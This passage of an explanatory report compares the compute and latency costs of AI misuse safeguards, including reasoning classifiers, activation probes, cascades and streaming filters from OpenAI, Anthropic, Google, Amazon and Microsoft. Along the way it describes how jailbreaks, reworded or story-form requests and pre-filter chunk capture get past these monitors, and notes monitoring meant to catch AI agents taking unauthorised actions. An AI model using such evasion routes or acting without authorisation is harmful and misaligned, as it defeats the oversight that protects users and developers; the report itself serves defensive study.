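| gpt-oss-20b, before safety training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

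The scores in the first column look low because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If there were ten and the errors were independent, 52.2% would mean about 94% accuracy on each one.

Training for the task raised scores more than model size did. It added 11.5 points to the smaller open model's score and 13.8 to the larger one's, and after training the larger model led by only 2.7 points. On the public datasets, the smaller model did as well as the larger or slightly better. A developer who wants a reasoning check could therefore use the 20-billion-parameter version, which needs much less compute, with little loss in accuracy. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also slightly outscored GPT-5 on the main test, although GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not tune for labelling. OpenAI wrote the policies and ran all the tests.

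The main benefit of reasoning is flexibility, since a conventional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Reasoning helps most with new kinds of harm, which have few training examples, or with subtle cases that small classifiers handle badly.

OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly for complex risks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the figure as only "thousands" and describes the trained classifier as faster and cheaper as well. Neither document gives the size of the advantage. Anthropic's use of classifiers for weapons-related misuse fits this advice, since the dangerous topics change slowly and Anthropic can generate as much training data as it needs.

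The guide also recommends filtering content before it reaches the reasoning model. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best in early testing, although the model can handle around 10,000. At the OpenRouter prices used earlier, with the same 1,500-token exchange and 300 tokens of reasoning, one check costs about $0.00024 with a 500-token policy and about $0.00095, four times as much, with a 10,000-token policy. A server that caches its processing of the policy would narrow that gap.

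Covering many subjects is harder. OpenAI found that each additional policy in the prompt makes the model slightly but meaningfully less accurate. A developer with ten policies of 500 tokens each could put them all in one check for about $0.0006, or run ten separate checks for about $0.0024. These figures assume 300 tokens of reasoning per check, though a model applying ten policies at once would probably produce more reasoning. A topic filter avoids much of this problem by also selecting which policy to apply, so the reasoning model considers the biology rules only when the conversation is about biology.

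Reasoning models may have another weakness as checkers, because they follow instructions and the text they check comes from users. The guide recommends putting the policy in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions, and the content in the user message. In one OpenAI test of conflicts between the two, the system message prohibited the model from saying "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user message was written to make it say so anyway. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 51.2% of these attempts, down from 63.9% before its safety training. The larger model resisted 72.8%, down from 78.0%. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the drop. It considers this less important for models that end users don't talk to directly, but an attacker could still write a message aimed at the checker. The test used ordinary chat rather than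 classification, so it doesn't show how often such a message would work.

The written reasoning is also an imperfect explanation of a decision. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that do not match the policy the model was given.

### OpenAI's 2026 systems

OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three use topic classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, followed by a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Sol and Terra also have a second set of topic classifiers that read the model's activations. If either set flags a message, the system sends it to the reasoning model. The second set should reduce the number of attacks that the first stage misses, but it also sends more harmless traffic to the reasoning model.

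The card includes the recall of the whole system, which is the share of harmful examples it catches. The examples are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how the system performs on ordinary traffic.

| Area | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks flagged the example, the checks often miss the same examples. In cybersecurity, the prompt check misses 25.1% and the answer check misses 20.2%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only 5.1%, but they miss 19.4%. Adding the prompt check to the answer check therefore catches less than one percentage point more in cybersecurity, and about five points more in biology. A prompt check can still stop an answer before it starts.

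The monitor can interrupt a task at any step, so longer tasks give it more chances to stop misuse. OpenAI's automated attackers found a universal jailbreak that barely affected Sol's abilities. When blocking was turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems that can each involve hundreds of steps, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes it solved none.

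Outside testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning model's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

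OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage monitor for Astra, the company's most capable model, released in September. Neither card's description of the monitor gives its compute overhead, so there is no figure to compare with the 16% from October 2025, and it isn't possible to tell whether the overhead of OpenAI's misuse checks has risen or fallen.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that a different safeguard, monitoring its own AI agents, adds "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", although the overhead varies substantially between workloads. This monitoring is meant to catch agents that misbehave, for instance by taking unauthorised actions, rather than users trying to misuse a model. It covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools inside the company.

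The 20% is measured against the compute being monitored, so unlike the 16%, it is already an overhead in the usual sense. The agent monitor also works in stages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff.

With Astra's release, OpenAI extended a version of this monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. It says this comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said the 20% reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute the monitoring covers.

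## Reading the guarded model's own activations

Anthropic replaced the first stage of its cascade with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. For each token, that model computes thousands of activations at each layer to predict the next one. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

### How a probe scores a conversation

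In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues write the probe's estimate after *t* tokens as:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, W is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The expression in brackets is a score called the logit, which σ converts into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, and 3 becomes 95%. The researchers find W and b by training on exchanges with known labels. ψₜ can hold activations from one layer or from all of them. When the probe used every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks in the researchers' tests got past it, and the share rose when it used fewer layers.

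Their cost example uses Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of these roughly 188,000 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. By a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 billion, so the probe would add 0.0007% to its compute and the small classifier would add 15%.

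The layer size in this example is probably too low, because *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) refers to neuron 4,916 in one layer of the same model. Even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would still be negligible. The count also leaves out moving activations in memory, which matters more during training than in use.

### Training for text that arrives one token at a time

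The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token while the answer is still being written. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. An ordinary loss would compare the score at every token with the final label, so training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, even though it is harmless.

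Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd activation could not flag a whole exchange:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

They then weighted each token's loss by how harmful the probe scored it:

loss = the sum over *t* of wₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z̄ ÷ τ) over all tokens

BCE is the same penalty as in Anthropic's first classifiers, and *y* is the label. The weights form a softmax with temperature τ = 1. The temperature controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

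As an invented example, take an exchange with only three averaged scores, −3, −3 and 2. The last one gets 98.7% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss if every token counts equally | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are right, since they are low during the harmless opening and high once the harm appears. Equal weights would still penalise the probe heavily, but softmax weights barely do. If the exchange is harmless, the single high score is a serious mistake because it could stop the answer in live use. Softmax weights penalise that mistake almost three times as heavily as equal weights do.

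Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results. The new loss also beat the one Anthropic had used for its first output classifier, which relied on the highest score so far. The older loss adjusts the probe using only one token at a time, which can make learning unstable.

In deployment, a moving average replaces the sliding window:

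new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average

This way, the server has to store only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. In Anthropic's earlier study, α was 0.5, so each token's influence halved with every token that followed.

### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

Anthropic had already compared probes with separate classifiers in its 2025 study of representation re-use. Cunningham and colleagues trained every detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, 2,500 prompts from earlier red-teaming, and harmless prompts. The guarded model was the largest in a family related to Claude 3 Sonnet, and the separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family.

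The researchers tried three ways of reducing a long prompt to one score. A mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a few dangerous sentences among thousands of harmless ones can have little effect on the score. A moving-average probe scores each token, smooths the scores, and keeps the highest result. A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt about whether the conversation contains harmful biology, and uses the activations at the last token.

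They also tried copying the model's last layer and training the copy to answer the suffix question, leaving the original unchanged. The classifier then shares nearly all of its computation with the guarded model, and training it cannot damage the model's other abilities.

| Detector | Illustrative compute overhead | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than one with 0.6% overhead |
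| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between those with 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those with 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as one with 25% |

A probe did at least as well as a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, and a model with one retrained layer did as well as a classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. On data like their training data, the partly retrained models did worse than their test results would suggest. The researchers think the larger model underneath helped these models recognise unfamiliar attacks.

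The accuracy results are more informative than the overheads, which are illustrative rather than measured. The study covered only prompts, and it reused attacks that red-teamers had aimed at other Claude models without knowing about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model the attacker is manipulating.

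Both methods also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, cutting its compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe was best when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute.

### Combining a probe with a classifier

For the production system, the researchers first tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not used in training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe missed fewer attacks than the earlier cascade's small first-stage classifier, and almost as few as its second-stage Haiku 4.5 classifier.

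Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave better results than either one alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers' logits helped much less. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which tends to overstate the benefit, but equal weights did nearly as well.

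The production system, published in January 2026, runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

For example, if the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.15, or a 46% probability of harm. In the earlier cascade, the second stage's score alone decided what happened to an escalated exchange. The new system still counts the probe's score after escalation, so an attacker has to lower a weighted average of the scores from two quite different detectors.

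Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about 8 times less compute than the earlier cascade and about 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The vulnerability rate, 0.005 per thousand queries, is the lowest among Anthropic's four systems, but one failure is too few to establish small differences. If the new system were only as robust as the earlier cascade, which had five failures in 569,000 queries, a result this good would still occur about half the time. If it were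 only as robust as the original pair of classifiers, which had 13 failures in 695,000, the chance would be about 15%. The evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic cut compute without losing robustness than the claim that robustness improved.

### Why 100-fold became 8-fold

Cunningham and colleagues reported that, in offline tests, a probe and classifier together could beat the Haiku classifier's robustness with 100 times less compute than running the Haiku classifier on every exchange. The live system's eightfold saving is far smaller mostly because it is measured against a cascade that had already cut more than half of that compute.

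If the probe is free, a system's cost relative to the Haiku classifier is roughly its escalation rate:

| System | Compute, relative to the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic | 100% | none |
| Earlier cascade, 10% escalated | 43% | 2.3-fold |
| Production system, 5.5% escalated | 5.5% | 18-fold |
| Offline test | about 1% | 100-fold |

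Dividing 43% by 5.5% gives 7.8, close to the reported eightfold saving. Measured against the same baseline as the offline test, the live system's saving was about 18-fold. The remaining gap comes from the escalation rate, since a 100-fold saving requires sending only about 1% of exchanges to the second stage. The researchers do not explain why the live system escalated 5.5%. They may have set a more cautious threshold, or real conversations may have triggered the probe more often than their test data.

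The same arithmetic helps explain why the earlier cascade used almost 30% more compute than the cascade formula predicted. The production system also uses almost 30% more than predicted. Both would match the formula if the new Haiku classifier used about 2.4 times less compute than the old exchange classifier, instead of the three times less that the researchers reported. The threefold figure may come from a different measurement.

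### Costs that the percentage leaves out

Compute overhead includes only the work done while the model serves users, so it excludes training a new probe for each guarded model. Anthropic developed its method on Sonnet 4, then used a probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations for the live system. A separate classifier works on text, so a developer can reuse it with a new guarded model, although they may want to retest it.

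Training a new probe probably uses little compute. The researchers needed only about a quarter of their training data, and using more did not help. They took their labels from a classifier the size of Sonnet 4, which would take a lot of compute to train, but found that the ordinary labels from their data pipeline worked about as well.

Handling the activations is harder. At the sizes in the Gemma example, with two bytes per number, the activations from all layers for a 10,000-token conversation take up 3.8 gigabytes. Cunningham and colleagues regenerated the activations during training because that was faster than moving them in and out of storage. They also found that faults in the software around a working classifier can let attacks through, so each deployment needs end-to-end tests.

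The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In the cascade, most of these false alarms only lead to a second check, but they affect scientists using the model for legitimate work. The average refusal rate could be low even if the rate among biologists is much higher, and the paper does not break down its live refusal rate by subject.

### More complex probes

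Some researchers have tried to make probes more accurate by adding a little computation. Oldfield and colleagues start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms that depend on combinations of activations:

score = w₀ + z · w₁ + the sum, for *k* from 2 to *n*, of Σᵣ λᵣ (z · uᵣ)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, and the uᵣ are directions that the classifier learns. The squared terms can detect pairs of activations that signal harm only when they occur together. The researchers train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so a developer can stop after any term and still have a working classifier, which they call a truncated polynomial classifier. Their cascade stops as soon as the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, so it computes further terms only for uncertain prompts.

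On WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, the five-term version improved the F1 score for all four models tested, but not by much:

| Guarded model | Linear probe (F1) | Five-term polynomial (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

For some categories of harm, accuracy improved by as much as 10%. Stopping early saves little computation in absolute terms. The full classifier has about 257 times as many weights as a linear probe on the same layer, but with 4,096 activations it needs only about 2 million operations, a tiny fraction of what the 4-billion-parameter model needs for one token. A developer who can spare a few million operations could compute every term.

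With the polynomial form, one can also calculate exactly how much each pair of activations contributed to a decision. In response to a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the pairs that contributed most each added only about 0.005 to a total score of 18.11, so the breakdown is hard for a person to use.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over each prompt, a method that had already done badly in Anthropic's 2025 study. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, showed that averaging can fail badly on very long prompts. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to screen because an attacker's can look almost the same as a defender's. The researchers used activations from one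 layer in the middle of the model and trained only on short prompts. They made long test prompts by surrounding a request with whole software projects, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They designed probes to detect short harmful passages even in long prompts. Their preferred probe learns how much weight to give each token, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, and keeps the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs.

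| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
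| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks but ranks last here because the weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

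Anthropic's linear probe may not fail in the same way. It uses all layers and a different training loss, while Google's linear probes used one layer. Google's researchers also say they tuned their training for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did clearly worse than a linear classifier from earlier work. However, Anthropic cut its offline test conversations to 20,000 tokens, so those tests included nothing as long as Google's long prompts.

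Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's weakness but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The preferred probe was nearly as accurate without that extra cost. Kramár and colleagues could store activations from the single layer they used on disk, and they trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points to pick the best.

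The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model monitor. Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that a very low or very high probe score is final, and only uncertain prompts go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash. The paper gives the share of prompts that go to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cost of one-fiftieth suggests about 2%, if the prompts are of similar length.

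Kramár and colleagues say that a monitor as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of serving it. One-fiftieth of that overhead would be roughly 2%, though the actual figure depends on how long the answers are. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, but the paper includes no overhead or flag rate from live traffic.

The probes were much weaker against disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the preferred probe missed 42.5% of them, twice as many as Flash missed. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

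### Requests that the model would have refused anyway

A monitor adds protection only when the guarded model would otherwise have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether monitors work on those requests. A language model wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests from public test sets, keeping the aim of each request the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

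Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The table shows how often the monitors caught the 344 indirect requests and how many they missed.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% | 153 |
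| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |

The linear probe caught the refused requests 3.2 times as often as the answered ones. The activations help explain why. When the wording was softer, the model's internal signal of harm fell and the model was more likely to answer, so a probe that relies on that signal will tend to miss the same requests. In Karne's tests, a change of wording was enough to shift the model's internal representations, although Anthropic argues that an attacker will find such representations much harder to manipulate than a model's answers.

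Escalating more traffic helps only partly. Karne tested a monitor built directly on the model's internal harm signal. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless prompts, it missed half of the indirect requests that the model answered. Combining monitors also helped less than in Anthropic's tests. At the same false-alarm rate, averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs.

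Karne's probes differ from Anthropic's in ways that could account for much of this. He trained them on 3,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm, while Anthropic generated large amounts of data about one narrow group of weapons. His probes also scored only the request, whereas Anthropic's probe keeps scoring as the model writes, so it could catch an indirect question once the answer becomes explicit. Nobody has published the same test for a production system, though Anthropic's red-teaming comes closer, since an attack counts only if the model gives a detailed answer.

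Training on varied wording reduced the problem for separate guard models. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on blunt, direct and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests, and its recall on indirect requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. When he varied the wording of only the harmful requests, recall reached 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. He did not try the same training on probes.

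## Delay before and during the answer

A safeguard's compute overhead is a poor predictor of how long it makes users wait. Anthropic's first input classifier accounted for nearly all of a 23.7% compute overhead, but an input classifier can run in parallel with the guarded model without delaying the answer. A guard that uses almost no compute still delays every answer if the model can't start until the guard finishes.

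The usual measure of delay before an answer is time to first token, the interval between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Most chat products then stream the rest, showing each token soon after the model produces it. A safeguard can delay the start, make the text arrive in bursts, or both.

The examples below use an invented model with a time to first token of 600 milliseconds and an output speed of 50 tokens, or about 200 characters, per second.

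### Checking the prompt

The simplest design runs the check first and starts the model only if the prompt passes, so every user waits for the whole check. If the check runs beside the model instead, users wait only when the check is the slower of the two:

added delay = the larger of 0 and (time for the check − time to first token)

| Time for the check | Added delay if it runs first | Added delay if it runs beside the model |
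|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms |
| 600 ms | 600 ms | 0 ms |
| 900 ms | 900 ms | 300 ms |

The slowest of the open guard models timed earlier took 486 milliseconds, so all of them would finish before this model's first token. However, those timings cover only texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

Running the check first does have the advantage of faster refusals. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, says in its documentation that users hear back sooner because a blocked request never reaches the model. This suits a service that blocks many requests. Anthropic's newest published system would refuse about one query in 2,000, so checking first would delay nearly all its users without this benefit.

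Cunningham and colleagues say that a small separate classifier need not increase the time to first token. It has to read slightly more text than the guarded model, but it is much smaller and can run in parallel. Long conversations could be an exception, because servers often store their processing of earlier messages. The guarded model then reads only the newest message, while a classifier without a similar store would have to reread the whole conversation.

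Some of the detectors that save the most compute are more likely to delay the answer. The suffix probe and the retrained layer may both do this, because the guarded model itself has to process the question added to the end of the prompt. A separate classifier can use several times as much compute without delaying the answer.

### Holding back the answer in blocks

A server can check an answer before the user sees it by collecting the text in blocks and releasing each block after checking it. Users wait while the model writes the whole first block. In Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models, agents check every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Developers can choose a larger interval, which means fewer checks and bigger chunks.

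The table shows the invented model with three block sizes, assuming that the answer is 2,000 characters long, each check takes 100 milliseconds, and the model keeps writing while a check runs.

| Block size | Extra wait for the first text | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 0.3 seconds | 40 |
| 200 characters | 1.1 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 characters | 5.1 seconds | 2 |

In all three cases the answer finishes only 0.1 seconds late, because the user waits at the end only for the final block's check. If the model paused for every check, the smallest blocks would add the most delay, 4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the largest.

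### Checking every token

A separate classifier that scores every token, as Anthropic's first output classifier did, can score a token only after the guarded model produces it. Each score therefore lags its token by at least one forward pass (one run through the classifier's network).

This lag stays constant as long as the classifier is faster than the model. If the classifier needs 5 milliseconds per token and the model needs 20, a server that waits for each score shows every token 5 milliseconds late, too little for anyone to notice. A classifier that needed 25 milliseconds per token would fall another 5 milliseconds behind with each token, and would be about 2.5 seconds late by the end of a 500-token answer. The server could also show tokens without waiting for their scores, but the user might then see a few harmful ones before the answer stops.

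A probe avoids the extra pass. Cunningham and colleagues say that both probes and partly retrained models can produce their scores while the guarded model is choosing its next token. A small delay remains because a model computes activations for its newest token only when it generates the next one. A server that checks every token before displaying it would therefore have to run one token behind, which is 20 milliseconds in the example.

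### A second check on a few requests

In a cascade, the second stage delays only the requests that the first stage escalates. Suppose the second stage takes one second and the server holds the answer until it finishes. At the 5.5% escalation rate of Anthropic's production system, the average delay is:

0.055 × 1,000 ms = 55 ms

The delay is a full second for 5.5% of requests and zero for the rest, which averages to 55 milliseconds. Engineers often track the 95th percentile, the delay that only one request in 20 exceeds. Here it would be the full second, because slightly more than one request in 20 is delayed. A check that took 55 milliseconds on every request would have the same average but would bother almost nobody.

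Anthropic's earlier cascade escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage took the same time in both systems, replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe cut the average delay from 100 to 55 milliseconds by nearly halving the number of people affected, while each of them waited as long as before. This is inferred from the escalation rates, since Cunningham and colleagues say only that two-stage checks delay a small fraction of inputs.

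The chance of a delay also grows over a conversation. If each of 20 messages had an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, 68% of conversations would include at least one delay. In practice, escalations probably cluster among certain users, so a biologist may wait repeatedly while most people never do.

A reasoning model can make the second stage much slower. At 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens of reasoning would take six seconds. OpenAI runs some of its reviews asynchronously to avoid this kind of delay.

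OpenAI's products notify users of some of these waits. Some requests about biology or cybersecurity trigger an extra automated check that can slow the response, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. In a June 2026 version of the article, OpenAI explains that the notice depends partly on recent account activity, so people whose earlier requests raised flags may wait more often. The notice also offers a retry with a faster model, which OpenAI warns may be less capable.

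### Measured delays

Developers publish far less about delay than about compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss delay without giving timings, and Amazon's documentation says only that checking blocks of text before releasing them adds "some latency". Neither source compares the delay caused by successive versions of a safeguard, so they provide no equivalent to the fall in Anthropic's compute overhead from 23.7% to roughly 1%. Most published measurements of delay come from academic tests on small open models.

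Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, compared separate guard models with a linear probe that interrupts the guarded model as it writes. At regular intervals, their system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and runs the probe on the activations at that marker. If the probe finds no harm, the system discards the copy and the answer continues.

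With models of 8 billion parameters, the probe took about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time the model needs to write one token, regardless of the answer's length. A separate guard took longer as the text grew, reaching nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. The probe used 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 938 megabytes for the guard. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the probe cut the success rate of four kinds of attack from over 50% to 2%.

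The added delay depends on how often the system checks. If the answer pauses for each check, checking every 100 tokens adds about 1% to the writing time, and checking every 25 tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did against those attacks, adds about 4%. A guard that reread everything written so far every 25 tokens would make 400 checks on a 10,000-token answer, averaging about 250 milliseconds each, for a total of 100 seconds of checking on an answer that takes 250 seconds to write.

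However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to separate guards. A guard can run in parallel, and it can store its earlier computations and process only the new tokens, as Anthropic's output classifier does. Zhang and colleagues describe guard models as flagging text only after the model has finished writing, but this is true only of guards that run once at the end.

The same researchers tested a version for developers who can't read a model's activations, for example because they use it through another company's service. The model writes up to 20 more tokens after the inserted marker, and the system stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. At 25 milliseconds per token, each check could delay the answer by half a second if the answer waited for it.

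Reading a model's activations can add more than a negligible delay. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) timed three methods that read activations and then alter them to make the model more or less likely to refuse. They ran each model on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, with four prompts at a time and 128 tokens per answer. The table shows how much longer generation took than with no intervention.

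| Guarded model | New method | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 13.6% | 9.7% |

Aziz and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, for comparison, and attribute their own method's lower overhead to running its classifier only once per prompt. On Gemma, their method's delay was too small to distinguish from zero. All three methods also change the model's activations, so these figures probably overstate the delay from a probe that only monitors them. But the figures come from short answers on small models, so they are weak evidence of the delay on a large model serving thousands of people at once.

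### Streaming with and without a buffer

Cloud services that host models let customers choose between waiting for safety checks and showing users unchecked text. By default, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails checks each chunk of an answer before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, checks them in the background, and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see inappropriate content until the check finishes. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as personal details.

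Microsoft offers the same choice for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. The delay in the default mode is noticeable. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for app developers, describes text arriving slowly "and in big chunks". Some users reported that switching to the asynchronous filter fixed this. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists that filter as a preview for approved customers only. By April 2026, any customer could turn it on, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*.

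Microsoft advertises "zero latency" from the asynchronous filter, but it guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That's around 170 words, which the invented model writes in about five seconds. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the filter stops the answer for containing protected material, but only after the service has sent all 991 characters of the flagged passage.

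Microsoft recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. It also advises developers who use the asynchronous filter to remove text that their app has already displayed. Removal can spare an ordinary user from an offensive passage, but it does little against misuse, because an attacker who connects to the service directly can save each chunk as it arrives.

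How much that matters depends on the harm. A thousand characters is too short for most of the detailed instructions that Anthropic's red-teamers wanted, but long enough for a password-stealing script. An attacker could also ask for a long procedure piece by piece and keep the start of each answer, although repeated flags might get the account suspended.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delayed streaming as an early, mild response to users it suspects of breaking its rules. The service runs extra checks before it sends any text, and if they fail, the user receives nothing. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI checks individual requests for cybersecurity risks and may block an answer with an error partway through the stream.

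## False refusals and switches to a weaker model

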